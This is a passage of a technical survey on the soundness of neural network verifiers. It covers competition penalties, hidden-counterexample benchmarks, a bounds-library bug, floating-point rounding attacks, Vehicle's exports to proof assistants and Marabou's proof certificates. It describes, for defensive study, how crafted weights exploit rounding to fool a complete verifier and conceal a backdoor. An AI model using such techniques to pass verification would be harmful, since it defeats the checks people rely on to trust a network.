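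Later editions of VNN-COMP required a counterexample for every sat answer. This rule can also penalise the wrong tool. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) reports in a footnote that the verifier α,β-CROWN returned sat for a query and a tool listed as CGD returned unsat. CGD was wrong, but α,β-CROWN was penalised instead because its developers produced their counterexample only after the competition.

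A false unsat counts as correct if no tool finds a counterexample. In 2023 Marabou reported proving every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou called. None of the participants had found a counterexample to any property in that benchmark.

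The latest edition had 13 tools and 3,373 queries in its main track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list penalties for eight of the tools:

| Tool | Unsat answers counted as correct | Penalised results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 94 |
| nnenum | 683 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 14 |
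| ACT | 799 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 2 |
| CORA | 878 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1 |

The last column counts both false unsat answers and sat answers with a missing or invalid counterexample. The second kind of error can't produce a false theorem. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that damaged its counterexamples.

The middle column may contain errors too. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and searches for extreme values. It reports unsat if the range it finds excludes a violation, although its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On a benchmark of image generators, it received credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool.

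ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties in the vision transformer benchmark, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. No tool found a counterexample. On another image benchmark, ACT proved only 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT may have a better method for vision transformers, but given what happened with Marabou in 2023, someone should check the 200 answers independently before a proof assistant accepts any of them.

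Five tools had no penalties. One of them, Vibecheck, came second overall with 3,108 solved queries. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. A user who trusts Vibecheck as an oracle therefore relies on code that an AI system largely wrote, and on the fact that no competitor refuted its answers.

### Hidden counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench, a benchmark that can reveal wrong answers without comparing tools. They trained networks to misclassify points they had chosen beforehand, so an unsat answer for a box containing such a point is certainly wrong.

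The points also had to be hard to find, because many verifiers first run a quick search for counterexamples and stop if they find one. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained each network to give the wrong label at the chosen points, by only a small margin, and the right label at all the points that a standard attack found nearby. They then ran much stronger attacks and kept only the counterexamples that those attacks missed. On the two networks they examined more closely, the hidden points were on average less than 0.001 from an input with the correct label.

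The result was 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. The networks are small, with inputs of 10 to 75 numbers, and their training data is random. Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per query, and three of them made false claims. The numbers below follow from the percentages they report:

| Verifier | False unsat answers | Networks concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
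| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input box | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input box | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | |

Marabou's 2024 version and PyRAT did not support the transformers, so they could not fail there.

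The errors on average pooling came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use to calculate bounds. An average pooling layer moves a window over its input and outputs the average of each window. auto_LiRPA assumed that the window always moves by its own width. Under that assumption, a window of two numbers turns the input 1, 3, 5, 7 into 2, 6. If the window moves one place at a time, the correct output is 2, 4, 6. For layers that didn't fit the assumption, the library calculated bounds for the wrong function without warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

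The two verifiers agreed on many of these false answers because they shared this code, so their agreement was weak evidence that the answers were correct. Marabou's developers suspect a bug in how Marabou interacts with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but don't know the exact cause.

No verifier made a false claim about the 137 counterexamples in networks with only ReLUs and ordinary fully connected or convolutional layers. This is reassuring for the simplest robustness theorems, though many of these queries timed out.

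SoundnessBench has since become part of VNN-COMP. In the 2025 competition, every SoundnessBench query had a counterexample (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 version of the benchmark also contains properties that several tools could prove, so a tool can no longer pass by never returning unsat.

### Rounding inside the verifier

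A verifier can also give a wrong answer without a programming mistake, because most neural network verifiers use floating-point arithmetic for speed. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reports that other researchers had already seen the verifiers Reluplex and MIPVerify give occasional wrong results on large benchmarks.

MIPVerify represents each undecided ReLU with a binary variable and passes the resulting optimisation problem to a solver such as Gurobi. In theory this method is complete, meaning that with enough time it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) points out that this guarantee assumes a reliable verifier and a network that calculates with unlimited precision.

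Zombori and colleagues tested the assumption with networks built for the purpose. The weights cause rounding errors in the optimisation program, and these errors hide inputs that change the label, so the verifier reports far more robustness than the network has. The researchers also used the method to conceal a backdoor, a pattern in the input that makes the network return a label the attacker chose. A very small random change to the weights defeats this attack, but they expected others to be possible.

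Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights. The attack matters when someone accepts a stranger's network because it passed verification.

### Rounding in the running network

Even a correct proof may not hold for the running network, where rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose that a neuron adds these three numbers in single precision:

a = 16,777,216, b = 1, c = −16,777,216

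The exact sum is 1. The number a is 2²⁴, and between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵ single precision can represent only even numbers. The two orders of addition give:

- (a + b) + c: the exact value of a + b is 16,777,217, which the hardware rounds to 16,777,216. Adding c gives 0.
- (a + c) + b: a + c is 0. Adding b gives 1.

Now suppose the classifier returns label A if the sum is above 0.5 and label B otherwise. A prover can correctly prove that the label is A, with a margin of 0.5. A program that adds from left to right returns B, because its rounding error of 1 is larger than the margin.

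The effect also occurs with small numbers. If we divide everything by 2²⁴, including the threshold, a and c become 1 and −1, and the error is about 6·10⁻⁸. Margins this small are rare for ordinary images, but an attacker can look for them.

Jia and Rinard did this with two networks trained to be robust, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Each had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. MIPVerify could prove robustness for 94.63% of the MNIST images with ε = 0.1, and for 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 images with ε = 2/255. The search for a failure had three steps:

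1. Darken an image for which MIPVerify reports robustness until it only just does so.
2. Ask the verifier for the point in the box where the correct label has nearly the smallest margin.
3. Change the pixels of that point at random by at most 2·10⁻⁷, stay inside the box, and keep the changes that reduce the margin.

They did this for 32 images from each collection and for five ways of computing the convolutional layers in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases they found an image inside the supposedly safe box with a different label:

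| Computation of the convolutional layers | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method computes convolutions faster but with larger rounding errors. The images and weights are the same in every row, so the differences between rows show that the program running the network affects the results. But MIPVerify also rounds, and the experiment does not separate its errors from PyTorch's. Some of the 82 cases may therefore break the second condition as well as the third.

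Looser verifiers were harder to exploit. CROWN, which uses bound propagation, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Its bounds are too loose to confirm the darkened images' narrow margins, so it produced no proofs for them that rounding errors could invalidate. Jia and Rinard still got a wrong answer from CROWN by building a network in which rounding activates a neuron that is always inactive in exact arithmetic.

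Some verifiers ensure that their own rounding can't lead to a false claim about the real-valued network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and colleagues call this theoretical soundness and show that it doesn't imply practical soundness, which requires the claim to hold for the outputs that the deployed program computes.

Their networks contain a part that is sensitive to the order or precision of the operations. This part has no effect in exact arithmetic, so a proof can be correct without accounting for it. The same network can then behave as proved in one deployment but swap the labels in another. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. The verifier's result may still be true of the real-valued network, because the cause is outside the verifier.

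VNN-COMP has a milder form of this problem when judging counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted inputs that violated the limits by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two opposite answers could then both count as correct. Since 2026 the input must satisfy the limits exactly. If the output satisfies its condition only within 10⁻⁴, the sat answer earns points but can't refute another tool's unsat. The organisers run the network with a fixed version of one program, so the judgement is repeatable but not exact.

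### Remedies and their costs

Using **exact fractions** removes rounding from the verifier, but Jia and Rinard expect the large calculations involved to be too slow. The program that prepares the query must also calculate exactly. The result then applies to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard had not found a deep learning library that supports this.

**Outward rounding** is faster. The verifier rounds each lower limit down and each upper limit up, so the true value stays between them. In the example above, a verifier that adds a and b first gets limits of 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. After it adds c, the limits are 0 and 2, which include both possible results. But if it adds a and c first, no rounding occurs and both limits are 1. It then proves label A, although a program that adds a and b first returns B. The limits are guaranteed to cover the running network's result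 only if the verifier adds in the same order as the network or allows for every order. PyRAT can run on a CPU or a graphics card, but its developers claim floating-point soundness only for the CPU.

**Bit-precise models** describe every rounding step in the formula. SMT solvers have a theory of floating-point numbers that can do this, but Jia and Rinard note that neural network solvers avoid it because it is slow. The formula must also fix the order of operations, so a new graphics card or library version may require a new proof. TorchLean, a Lean library for neural networks, puts a floating-point model inside the prover.

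A safety margin lets the proof stay in real arithmetic. Let s be the exact difference between the score of the correct label and the highest score of any other label, and let E be a proved upper bound on the rounding error in computing s. If s > E at every point of the box, the computed difference is positive, so the label can't change. The solver can prove s > E with the same kind of query as before.

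The difficult part is E. For a sum of n numbers in single precision, a standard estimate that holds for every order of addition is:

E ≈ (n − 1)·2⁻²⁴·(|x₁| + ... + |xₙ|)

In the example this gives about 4, so a margin of 0.5 is not enough. For a neuron with 784 inputs, the factor in front of the absolute values is about 0.00005, and later layers can magnify the error. Bfloat16, a shorter number format common in machine learning hardware, has 8 significant binary digits, which makes the factor 65,536 times larger if the additions also use it. When E is large, fewer inputs qualify for a theorem.

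Jia and Rinard argue against guessing the margin, for example by proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. They point out that nothing guarantees the error is smaller than the guess, and that an attacker can rescale a network's scores to enlarge the error.

Coarser numbers can make the verifier and the running network agree completely. If all exact results of a layer are multiples of some step, and the rounding error is always less than half a step, the program can round to the nearest multiple and recover the exact result. This restricts the network, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

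### Which errors a proof checker would catch

A proof checker can catch a solver's error only if it starts from the right formula, as the bug in auto_LiRPA shows. A prover that defines the pooling layer itself and checks each proof step against that definition will expose the error. But a checker that receives its constraints from the faulty library can confirm a valid proof about the wrong layer. The formula then doesn't mean the same as the theorem, which violates the first condition.

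| Error | Condition it breaks | Would a proof checker catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong unsat from a general SMT solver | Second | Yes |
| Marabou's false claims about tanh networks and transformers | Second | Yes, if the solver can produce proofs for these networks |
| Wrong pooling layer in auto_LiRPA | First or second | Only if the check starts from the correct layer |
| Rounding inside the verifier, as in Zombori and colleagues' attack | Second | Yes, if the checker calculates exactly |
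| Jia and Rinard's darkened images | Third, possibly also second | Only where the claim is false for the real-valued network |
| Szász and colleagues' networks that react to their deployment | Third | No |

Ladner and colleagues name unsat proofs as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP. Requiring these proofs would settle whether ACT's 200 answers about vision transformers are right for the networks as real-valued functions, but not which label a particular graphics card computes for an input near the decision boundary.

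## Specifications shared between verifier and prover, 2022 to 2026

A solver's correct answer supports a theorem only if the formula it checked means the same thing as the theorem. Before 2022, anyone who wanted to use a Marabou result in a proof had to write the property twice, once as inequalities for Marabou and once in the prover's language, and then judge informally whether the two agreed. With Vehicle, the specification language that connected Agda to Marabou, the user writes the property once, and the compiler turns it into queries for Marabou and a file that a prover can import.

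*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) introduced the tool of the same name, with Agda as its only prover. By 2026, Daggitt and colleagues had added Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, a commercial prover whose language is based on OCaml. In all four provers the network is an opaque function. The prover has access to the network's input and output types and the property that Marabou verified, but not to its weights.

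### Writing the property once

The robustness claim for the small example network, which assigns label A when its output is below 1.5, looks like this in Vehicle:

```
@network
f : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

@parameter
epsilon : Real

inBox : Tensor Real [2] -> Bool
inBox x = forall i . 0.5 - epsilon <= x ! i <= 0.5 + epsilon

@property
robust : Bool
robust = forall x . inBox x => f x ! 0 < 1.5
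```

A tensor is an array of numbers, here a list of two inputs or one output, and "x ! i" is the entry at position i. The specification gives only the type of the network f. The user supplies the network itself when running Vehicle, as a file in ONNX, the standard format for exchanging networks, and supplies the value of epsilon in the same way. For ε = 0.5, the property becomes a single Marabou query:

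```
x0 >= 0
x0 <= 1
x1 >= 0
x1 <= 1
y0 >= 1.5
```

Vehicle negates the claim automatically, so the user can't get this step wrong. The query is unsatisfiable by the hand proof above, so the property holds.

*Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a chapter of the Vehicle tutorial, does the same for MNIST. The property requires the sample's labelled digit to score strictly higher than every other digit on all valid images within ε of the sample. Vehicle compiles this to nine queries per image, one for each other digit, and reports a separate result for each image. In the example run, both images pass with ε = 0.005. The label comes from the data, not the network, so an image that the network misclassifies can't pass. This makes the property stricter than the definition of local robustness used so far.

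Vehicle's language can express more than Marabou can decide. For example, a user could define the box with the Euclidean distance, but this involves squares, and Marabou handles only linear constraints. Vehicle rejects such a specification and identifies the part responsible. Vehicle can also turn a specification into a loss function, which measures how badly a network violates the property. Training can then reduce this loss, but the user still has to verify the trained network.

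### What the provers receive

After a successful verification, Vehicle can export the specification to a prover. The robustness claim would take the following forms, in a simplified notation based on the files that Daggitt and colleagues print for another example:

| Prover | The network | The verified property |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agda | postulate f : Input → Output | robust : ∀ x → InBox x → LabelA x, with a call to Vehicle as its proof |
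| Rocq | Parameter f : Input -> Output | Axiom robust : forall x, inBox x -> labelA x |
| Isabelle/HOL | fixes f :: "Input => Output" | assumes robust: "∀x. inBox f x --> labelA f x" |
| Imandra | let f : input -> output = [@@opaque] | axiom robust x = in_box x ==> label_a x |

A later proof can use this property to conclude that the input (0.3, 0.9) has label A, but it can't calculate the network's output for that input because f has no definition.

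In Agda, the proof of the property is a macro that calls Vehicle to check whether verification succeeded. The macro needs the `--allow-exec` option, as Schmitty does. Agda treats the result as proved, but the user is relying on an oracle, as with the axioms in Rocq and Imandra.

The exports also differ in how they represent numbers. Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra have usable real numbers, but Agda's standard library doesn't, so Vehicle translates the type Real to Agda's rational numbers. This is acceptable for a ReLU network with rational weights, because it only adds, multiplies and compares, and so turns rational inputs into rational outputs. A claim that Marabou has proved for all real inputs therefore also holds for the rational ones. Rational numbers can't exactly represent a network with tanh, because tanh(1) is irrational, and Daggitt and colleagues restrict the Agda translation to networks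 without such functions.

### Axioms and locales

Hiding the network from the prover can let a solver error go undetected. Suppose again that a faulty verifier reports an output below 0.5 on the whole square, although the output at (0, 1) is 1. This led to a contradiction when the prover could evaluate the network, but it doesn't in a file exported by Vehicle, because nothing in the file allows the prover to calculate f(0, 1). The axiom is consistent, since a function that always returns 0 satisfies it. The prover's theory stays sound, but theorems that use the axiom no longer describe the actual network, and the prover reports no error.

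Two axioms can still contradict each other. If the user also correctly verifies that f(0, 1) is at least 0.9, the exported file implies that f(0, 1) is both at least 0.9 and below 0.5. Anyone who imports this file in Rocq can then prove any statement, including statements about other networks.

Isabelle avoids this with a locale, a named context that fixes some unspecified objects and makes assumptions about them. A theorem proved inside the locale has the following meaning outside it:

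for every function f, if f satisfies the assumptions, then the conclusion holds for f

If a locale's assumptions contradict each other, no function satisfies them, so the theorem is still true but applies to no network. The rest of the Isabelle theory is unaffected. Daggitt and colleagues chose locales for the Isabelle export because the kernel checks all of it without accepting a new axiom. Rocq has a similar feature, called sections, but the exported Rocq files use global axioms instead.

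The locale does not prove that the actual network satisfies the assumptions. A user could establish this in Isabelle by supplying a definition of the network and a proof of the property. Daggitt and colleagues suggest that solver certificates could eventually provide the proof. Without one, the conclusion about the actual network still depends on Marabou and Vehicle, but this dependence appears as a condition in the theorem.

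### The verification cache

Agda users often run the type checker several times a minute, while verifying a large network can take hours or days. Vehicle therefore stores the result in a cache:

1. It compiles the specification to queries and saves them on disk. With them it saves the location and hash of every network and dataset file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents.
2. It runs Marabou on each query and records the answers.
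3. When Agda checks the proof, Vehicle calculates the hashes again. If they match, it returns the stored result without running Marabou.
4. If a file has changed, the Agda proof fails.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, present this as a solution to a maintenance problem. People retrain networks, so a copy inside the prover would soon differ from the one in use. Retraining the example network would change its hash, and Agda would reject the old theorem.

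Daggitt and colleagues list cache support for Agda and Rocq but not for Isabelle and Imandra. Isabelle and Imandra therefore still accept an exported file after the network is retrained, and the user has to remember to verify the new network and export the result again. Even the Rocq files they print contain an ordinary axiom with no visible call to the cache.

The hash only partly ensures that the verified network is the one that runs. It identifies a file, but the same file can give different outputs on different hardware. In the 2025 *Vehicle* paper, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues say that Vehicle assumes networks over the real numbers, and they call the treatment of reduced-precision numbers an open problem. The hash also doesn't show whether Marabou's stored answer was right.

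### Keeping a car on the road

Vehicle's standard example comes from a 1990 paper by Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Strother Moore. A car drives along a straight road of width 6 in a changing crosswind, and a controller adjusts its sideways velocity. In the Vehicle version the controller is a network c. Let p be the car's distance from the middle of the road, v its sideways velocity, w the wind speed and s the latest sensor reading, all of which start at 0. In each time step they change as follows:

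w′ = w + wind shift

p′ = p + v + w′

s′ = p′ + sensor error

v′ = v + c(s′, s)

The wind shift is at most 1 in either direction and the sensor error at most 0.25. The theorem says that the car never leaves the road, so |p| ≤ 3 after any number of steps. Its proof needs one property of the network:

if |s′| ≤ 3.25 and |s| ≤ 3.25, then |c(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25

The rest is an induction over time. Let q = p + v + w, which is the car's next position if the wind doesn't change. We show that |q| stays below 2:

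1. At the start, q = 0.
2. Suppose |q| < 2. The next position is p′ = q + wind shift, so |p′| < 3 and the car is on the road. The new sensor reading is then below 3.25 in size, as was the previous one, so the network's property applies.
3. The new value is q′ = p′ + v′ + w′. Since v + w′ = p′ − p, this equals c(s′, s) + 2p′ − p.
4. Replacing positions with sensor readings changes 2p′ by at most 0.5 and p by at most 0.25. So |q′| < 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.

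This argument works for every function c with the stated property, so the prover doesn't need access to the network. Marabou only has to show that the particular network has the property. Automated tools that follow the car and network together usually cover a limited time, rarely more than a few hundred steps according to Daggitt and colleagues.

The network doesn't receive its inputs in metres. A separate function first rescales each reading from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1, by adding 4 and dividing by 8. The user includes this function in the specification but writes the property itself in metres. Vehicle then works out the limits for the network's inputs, x0 and x1. The reading 3.25 becomes 0.90625 and −3.25 becomes 0.09375, while the condition on the output y0 becomes:

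2.75 < y0 + 16·x0 − 8·x1 < 5.25

The specification can be violated in two ways, so Vehicle generates two queries. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about physical quantities with proofs about a network's rescaled inputs. The error in the earlier temperature example arose in this gap. With Vehicle, a person can still write the wrong rescaling function, but no longer has to apply it by hand to every limit.

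A robustness theorem can replace the car's property in such a proof because it has the same form. It states that for every input in a box, the correct label's score exceeds each rival's, which is a set of linear bounds on the outputs. This is slightly simpler than the car's bound, which combines inputs and outputs. Many verifiers based on bound propagation can't handle that combination, which was one reason Daggitt and colleagues chose Marabou. However, the exported examples that they and later papers print are controllers, not image classifiers.

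The car's network has over 20,000 neurons, about a thousand times as many as in earlier proofs of this kind in provers. Daggitt and colleagues admit that the task requires far fewer. A single neuron that computes s − 2s′ would be enough, since it makes the expression in the property exactly 0. The large network shows that size hardly affects the work Agda has to do, but it gives little evidence of how hard a safety property Marabou can prove for a network that large.

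### Checking the translation

The user must trust Vehicle to produce both the queries and the exported file correctly. Daggitt and colleagues proved the translation to queries correct in Agda, using a formal model of Vehicle's language. They had not formalised the export to provers, and the later paper gives only a pen-and-paper proof for one stage of the export.

Agda and Rocq distinguish between a truth value that a program can compute and a proposition that someone has to prove. The condition in "if x ≤ 0 then 0 else 1" must be a computable truth value. A claim about f(x) for all real x must be a proposition, because the prover can't compute whether it is true. Vehicle's users don't see this distinction because the language uses the same words "and", "or" and "not" for both, so the compiler has to decide which kind is meant in each place.

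The compiler does this with its type checker, which leaves every such operation undecided until the context determines its type. If a function occurs in both kinds of context, the exported file contains two versions of it. The paper proof shows that this step preserves the meaning of a specification, assuming that the programs for type checking, solving the resulting constraints and creating the two versions are all correct. The proof doesn't cover the last step, which prints the result in the prover's language and takes 720 to 981 lines of Haskell per prover.

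The files printed for the car suggest that errors can occur there. The rescaling function is (x + 4)/8 in the Agda and Imandra files, but the Rocq file omits the brackets, so by the usual precedence rules it computes x + 4/8, which is x + 0.5.

This changes the Rocq axiom. For example, the readings 3.2 and 0 correspond to the network inputs 0.9 and 0.5, and Marabou's result implies that the output there is between −7.65 and −5.15. With the formula in the Rocq file, the readings 0.4 and 0 give the same network inputs, but the axiom implies an output between −2.05 and 0.45. No network can satisfy both ranges, so the axiom is false for every network that passes verification. Rocq cannot detect this because the network is opaque.

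If the brackets are missing only in the printed listing, the Rocq proof is unaffected. If they are also missing in the generated file, the Rocq theorem describes a different controller. The car would still be safe, provided its software rescales correctly, because Marabou verified the right property. Daggitt and colleagues consider the risk of such mismatches low because Vehicle's language is small. The small language makes the exported files short enough to read, and comparing the files for two provers reveals this difference.

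### A drug-dosing device

The most demanding use of Vehicle so far is a 2026 Rocq proof about a device that gives a patient the antibiotic vancomycin. The network takes the drug's current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs and 9,089 parameters in total. Daggitt and colleagues trained it with Vehicle. The theorem is that the drug's concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the device gives.

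After a dose D, the concentration at time t is:

C(t) = D·kₐ/(V·(kₐ − kₑ))·(e^(−kₑ·t) − e^(−kₐ·t))

Here V is the volume of blood, and kₐ and kₑ describe how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The concentration first rises to a peak and then falls. The proof assumes that the device waits at least until the peak has passed before it gives the next dose, so the drug from all earlier doses is decreasing when a new dose is due. From then on, the old drug contributes at most its present concentration and the new dose at most its own peak. It is therefore enough to show for every dose that:

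current concentration + peak of the new dose ≤ safe limit

Marabou can't check this directly because the peak contains exponentials. For the values in the exported file (kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5 and V = 10), the two exponentials at the peak are about 0.41495 and 0.32274. The specification replaces them with fractions slightly above or below these values, so the peak is at most 0.0416 times the dose, a linear bound that Marabou can handle. CoqInterval, a Rocq library for proving numerical bounds, confirms that the fractions are on the correct sides of the exponentials. The sigmoid examples in Amethyst and StarChild lacked such a proof.

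The whole Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines and relies heavily on existing libraries for derivatives, limits and exponentials. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose prover that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time.

Marabou's limitations with strict inequalities forced a change to the specification. The safe limit is 30. To prove that a sum is at most 30, a solver has to refute that it is greater than 30, which is a strict inequality. Claiming that the sum is below 30 avoids this but is false when the concentration is already exactly 30, since even a dose of 0 leaves it there. The exported file therefore contains three properties:

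- If the concentration is at most 29.7, the sum stays below 30.
- If it is between 29.7 and 30, the dose is below 0.001.
- The dose is always greater than 0.

The three properties don't quite imply the original condition. If the concentration is exactly 30, the third property requires a positive dose, which raises the peak above 30 by up to 0.00004. The main theorem as printed assumes the original condition for all concentrations from 0 to 30, so a proof from the three properties needs an additional argument. One exists, because with these parameters and two time units between doses, each dose has fallen below 1% of its peak when the next is due, which leaves the concentration far below 29.7. Daggitt and colleagues state that the properties in their specification are sufficient for the main theorem.

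The theorem also depends on the definition of total concentration, which, as printed, includes only the doses the device has given. If a patient already has the drug in their blood at the start, that amount affects the first dose but isn't counted, so the theorem doesn't bound the patient's true total.

The exported file defines kₐ as 9/2 and then adds an axiom that kₐ is positive, along with similar axioms about the other parameters. This is an avoidable weakness, since Rocq could prove all of these by calculation. A wrong axiom about kₐ would contradict its definition and make Rocq's theory inconsistent.

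### Why the network stays outside the prover

Most connections between provers and solvers start from a claim written in the prover, as in Sledgehammer or F*. Daggitt and colleagues chose a separate language and give several reasons for not defining the network in the prover:

- Realistic networks seem too large to represent in a prover, given the trouble with scale in earlier attempts.
- Training a network to satisfy the specification requires machine learning libraries such as PyTorch, which no prover they know of supports.
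- For networks with many inputs, even generating the queries may be too slow inside a prover.
- Networks often run on special hardware, for which provers offer no support either.
- Developers would have to repeat the work for each prover.
- Machine learning engineers are unlikely to use a tool that requires them to work in a prover.

The size of Vehicle's code supports the point about repeated work. Its training and verification parts have about 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 of Python, while adding a prover takes fewer than 1,000 lines in the compiler and a library of about 180 to 1,750 lines in the prover. The shortest library is for Isabelle, which already had a formalisation of tensors. The argument from scale could weaken as provers improve. The reasons concerning training and users would remain, but a prover could still check the solver's result afterwards.

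Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks. Vehicle's compiler joins the trusted base, along with Marabou, and users can't reason about the inside of the network. They know of no practical system proof that requires such reasoning, and suggest that a network with meaningful internal parts could be split into several networks, each with its own specification. The second drawback doesn't weaken the car and drug proofs, but it removes a simple safeguard, because users can't run the network in the prover on a few inputs to see whether the exported property is plausible.

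### CAISAR and the work with KeYmaera X

CAISAR, a platform from the French research institute CEA List, also lets users write a property once, but it concentrates on verifiers. It builds on Why3, a tool for verifying ordinary programs, and uses Why3's language, WhyML. *CAISAR* (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, 2022) uses WhyML to define robustness as the network giving the same answer for every input within ε of the original. An MNIST example in the CAISAR manual is closer to Vehicle's definition because it takes the required label from the data.

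*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAISAR can send a specification to nine verification tools, including winners of VNN-COMP. CAISAR can run several of them on the same question and show which ones succeeded. This offers some protection against a bug in one verifier, unless the verifiers share the faulty code, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did.

CAISAR can also handle properties of more than one network, such as the property that, for any five inputs between 0 and 1, the first outputs of two networks never differ by more than 0.125. The usual query language allows only one network, so CAISAR moves parts of the specification into the network. In this example, it can combine the two networks and a subtraction into a single network whose output the verifier must bound. A user could compare a network before and after retraining this way. Vehicle's language also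 allows such properties, but according to its tutorial, Marabou accepts only one use of a network per specification.

Alberti and colleagues say CAISAR closes the embedding gap because the specification can include the rescaling of inputs, which CAISAR carries over into the queries. Daggitt and colleagues disagree, because they think closing the gap also requires connecting the result to a proof about the surrounding system. They pointed out in 2026 that CAISAR can't export specifications to a prover. By their definition, CAISAR covers only the half of the gap between the user and the verifier. That is enough for someone who wants a robustness result and no larger theorem, and for that person CAISAR's choice of nine verifiers is an advantage over Vehicle.

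*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts instead with a proof about the physical system. Its method, VerSAILLE, takes a control envelope, which describes the actions that are safe in each state, and uses the logic behind KeYmaera X to prove that a controller is safe if it stays within the envelope. VerSAILLE then turns the envelope into a specification for the network, which a neural network verifier checks. The corresponding specification for the car is |c(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25.

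Many physical laws lead to conditions that contain products or squares. Braking distance, for example, grows with the square of the speed. Teuber's group developed Mosaic, a procedure that checks such polynomial conditions for piecewise-linear networks. It is complete, so given enough time it either proves the condition or finds where it fails. On a standard aircraft collision avoidance problem, the group proved safety over an unlimited time horizon in some scenarios and listed all the regions with counterexamples in the unsafe ones.

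Marabou couldn't have checked these conditions, so in this respect the method goes beyond Vehicle. But its two halves were connected only on paper, so if someone had made a unit or sign error when copying the condition from the prover to the verifier, both programs could still have reported success. Samuel Teuber later joined the Vehicle project and built its Isabelle export. Vehicle's language can already express polynomial conditions, but Daggitt and colleagues say that Vehicle can't use the verifiers for such conditions until those verifiers support version 2.0 of the query language VNN-LIB.

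## Certificates that a prover can check, 2022 to 2026

Vehicle and VerSAILLE accept a verifier's unsat answer without checking it. Since 2022, Marabou has been able to output a certificate with this answer, so that a much simpler program can confirm it. Isac and colleagues built this feature and knew of no other neural network verifier that had it. Their checker was an ordinary C++ program. Two of them, Omri Isac and Guy Katz, then worked with others on a second checker in Imandra, and by 2025 this group had proved it correct there.

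### The Farkas lemma for networks

Marabou represents a query as a list of variables, a set of linear equations between them, and a lower and an upper limit for each variable. For the example network, the variables are x1, x2, z1, z2 and y, the ReLU outputs f1 and f2, and two auxiliary variables a1 and a2. Each auxiliary variable is the difference between a ReLU's output and its input, a = f − z. It is never negative, and it is 0 when the ReLU is active. The equations are:

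1. 2·x1 + x2 − z1 = 0
2. x2 − x1 − z2 = 0
3. 2·f2 − f1 − y = 0
4. f1 − z1 − a1 = 0
5. f2 − z2 − a2 = 0

The equations' coefficients form a matrix A with one row per equation and one column per variable, so the equations become A·x = 0, where x is the list of all nine variables. The lower and upper limits form two more lists, l and u, with l ≤ x ≤ u. Here the box gives the limits for x1 and x2, and the negated claim gives y ≥ 1.5. The query lists the ReLU constraints f1 = ReLU(z1) and f2 = ReLU(z2) separately.

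Without the ReLU constraints, the problem is linear. Isac and colleagues adapted a classical result on linear inequalities, the Farkas lemma, to problems of this form. Exactly one of these two statements is true:

- There is an x with A·x = 0 and l ≤ x ≤ u.
- There is a list of multipliers w, one for each equation, such that w·A·x < 0 for every x with l ≤ x ≤ u.

To form w·A·x, we multiply the left side of each equation by its multiplier and add the results. If some x satisfied all the equations, every left side would be 0, and so would the sum. So if the sum is negative for every x within the limits, the equations have no solution there, and w is a contradiction vector.

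Checking w takes little work. The sum is linear, so the checker finds its largest possible value by substituting the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. It accepts w if that value is negative. The calculation needs no division, which makes it less sensitive to rounding, according to Isac and colleagues.

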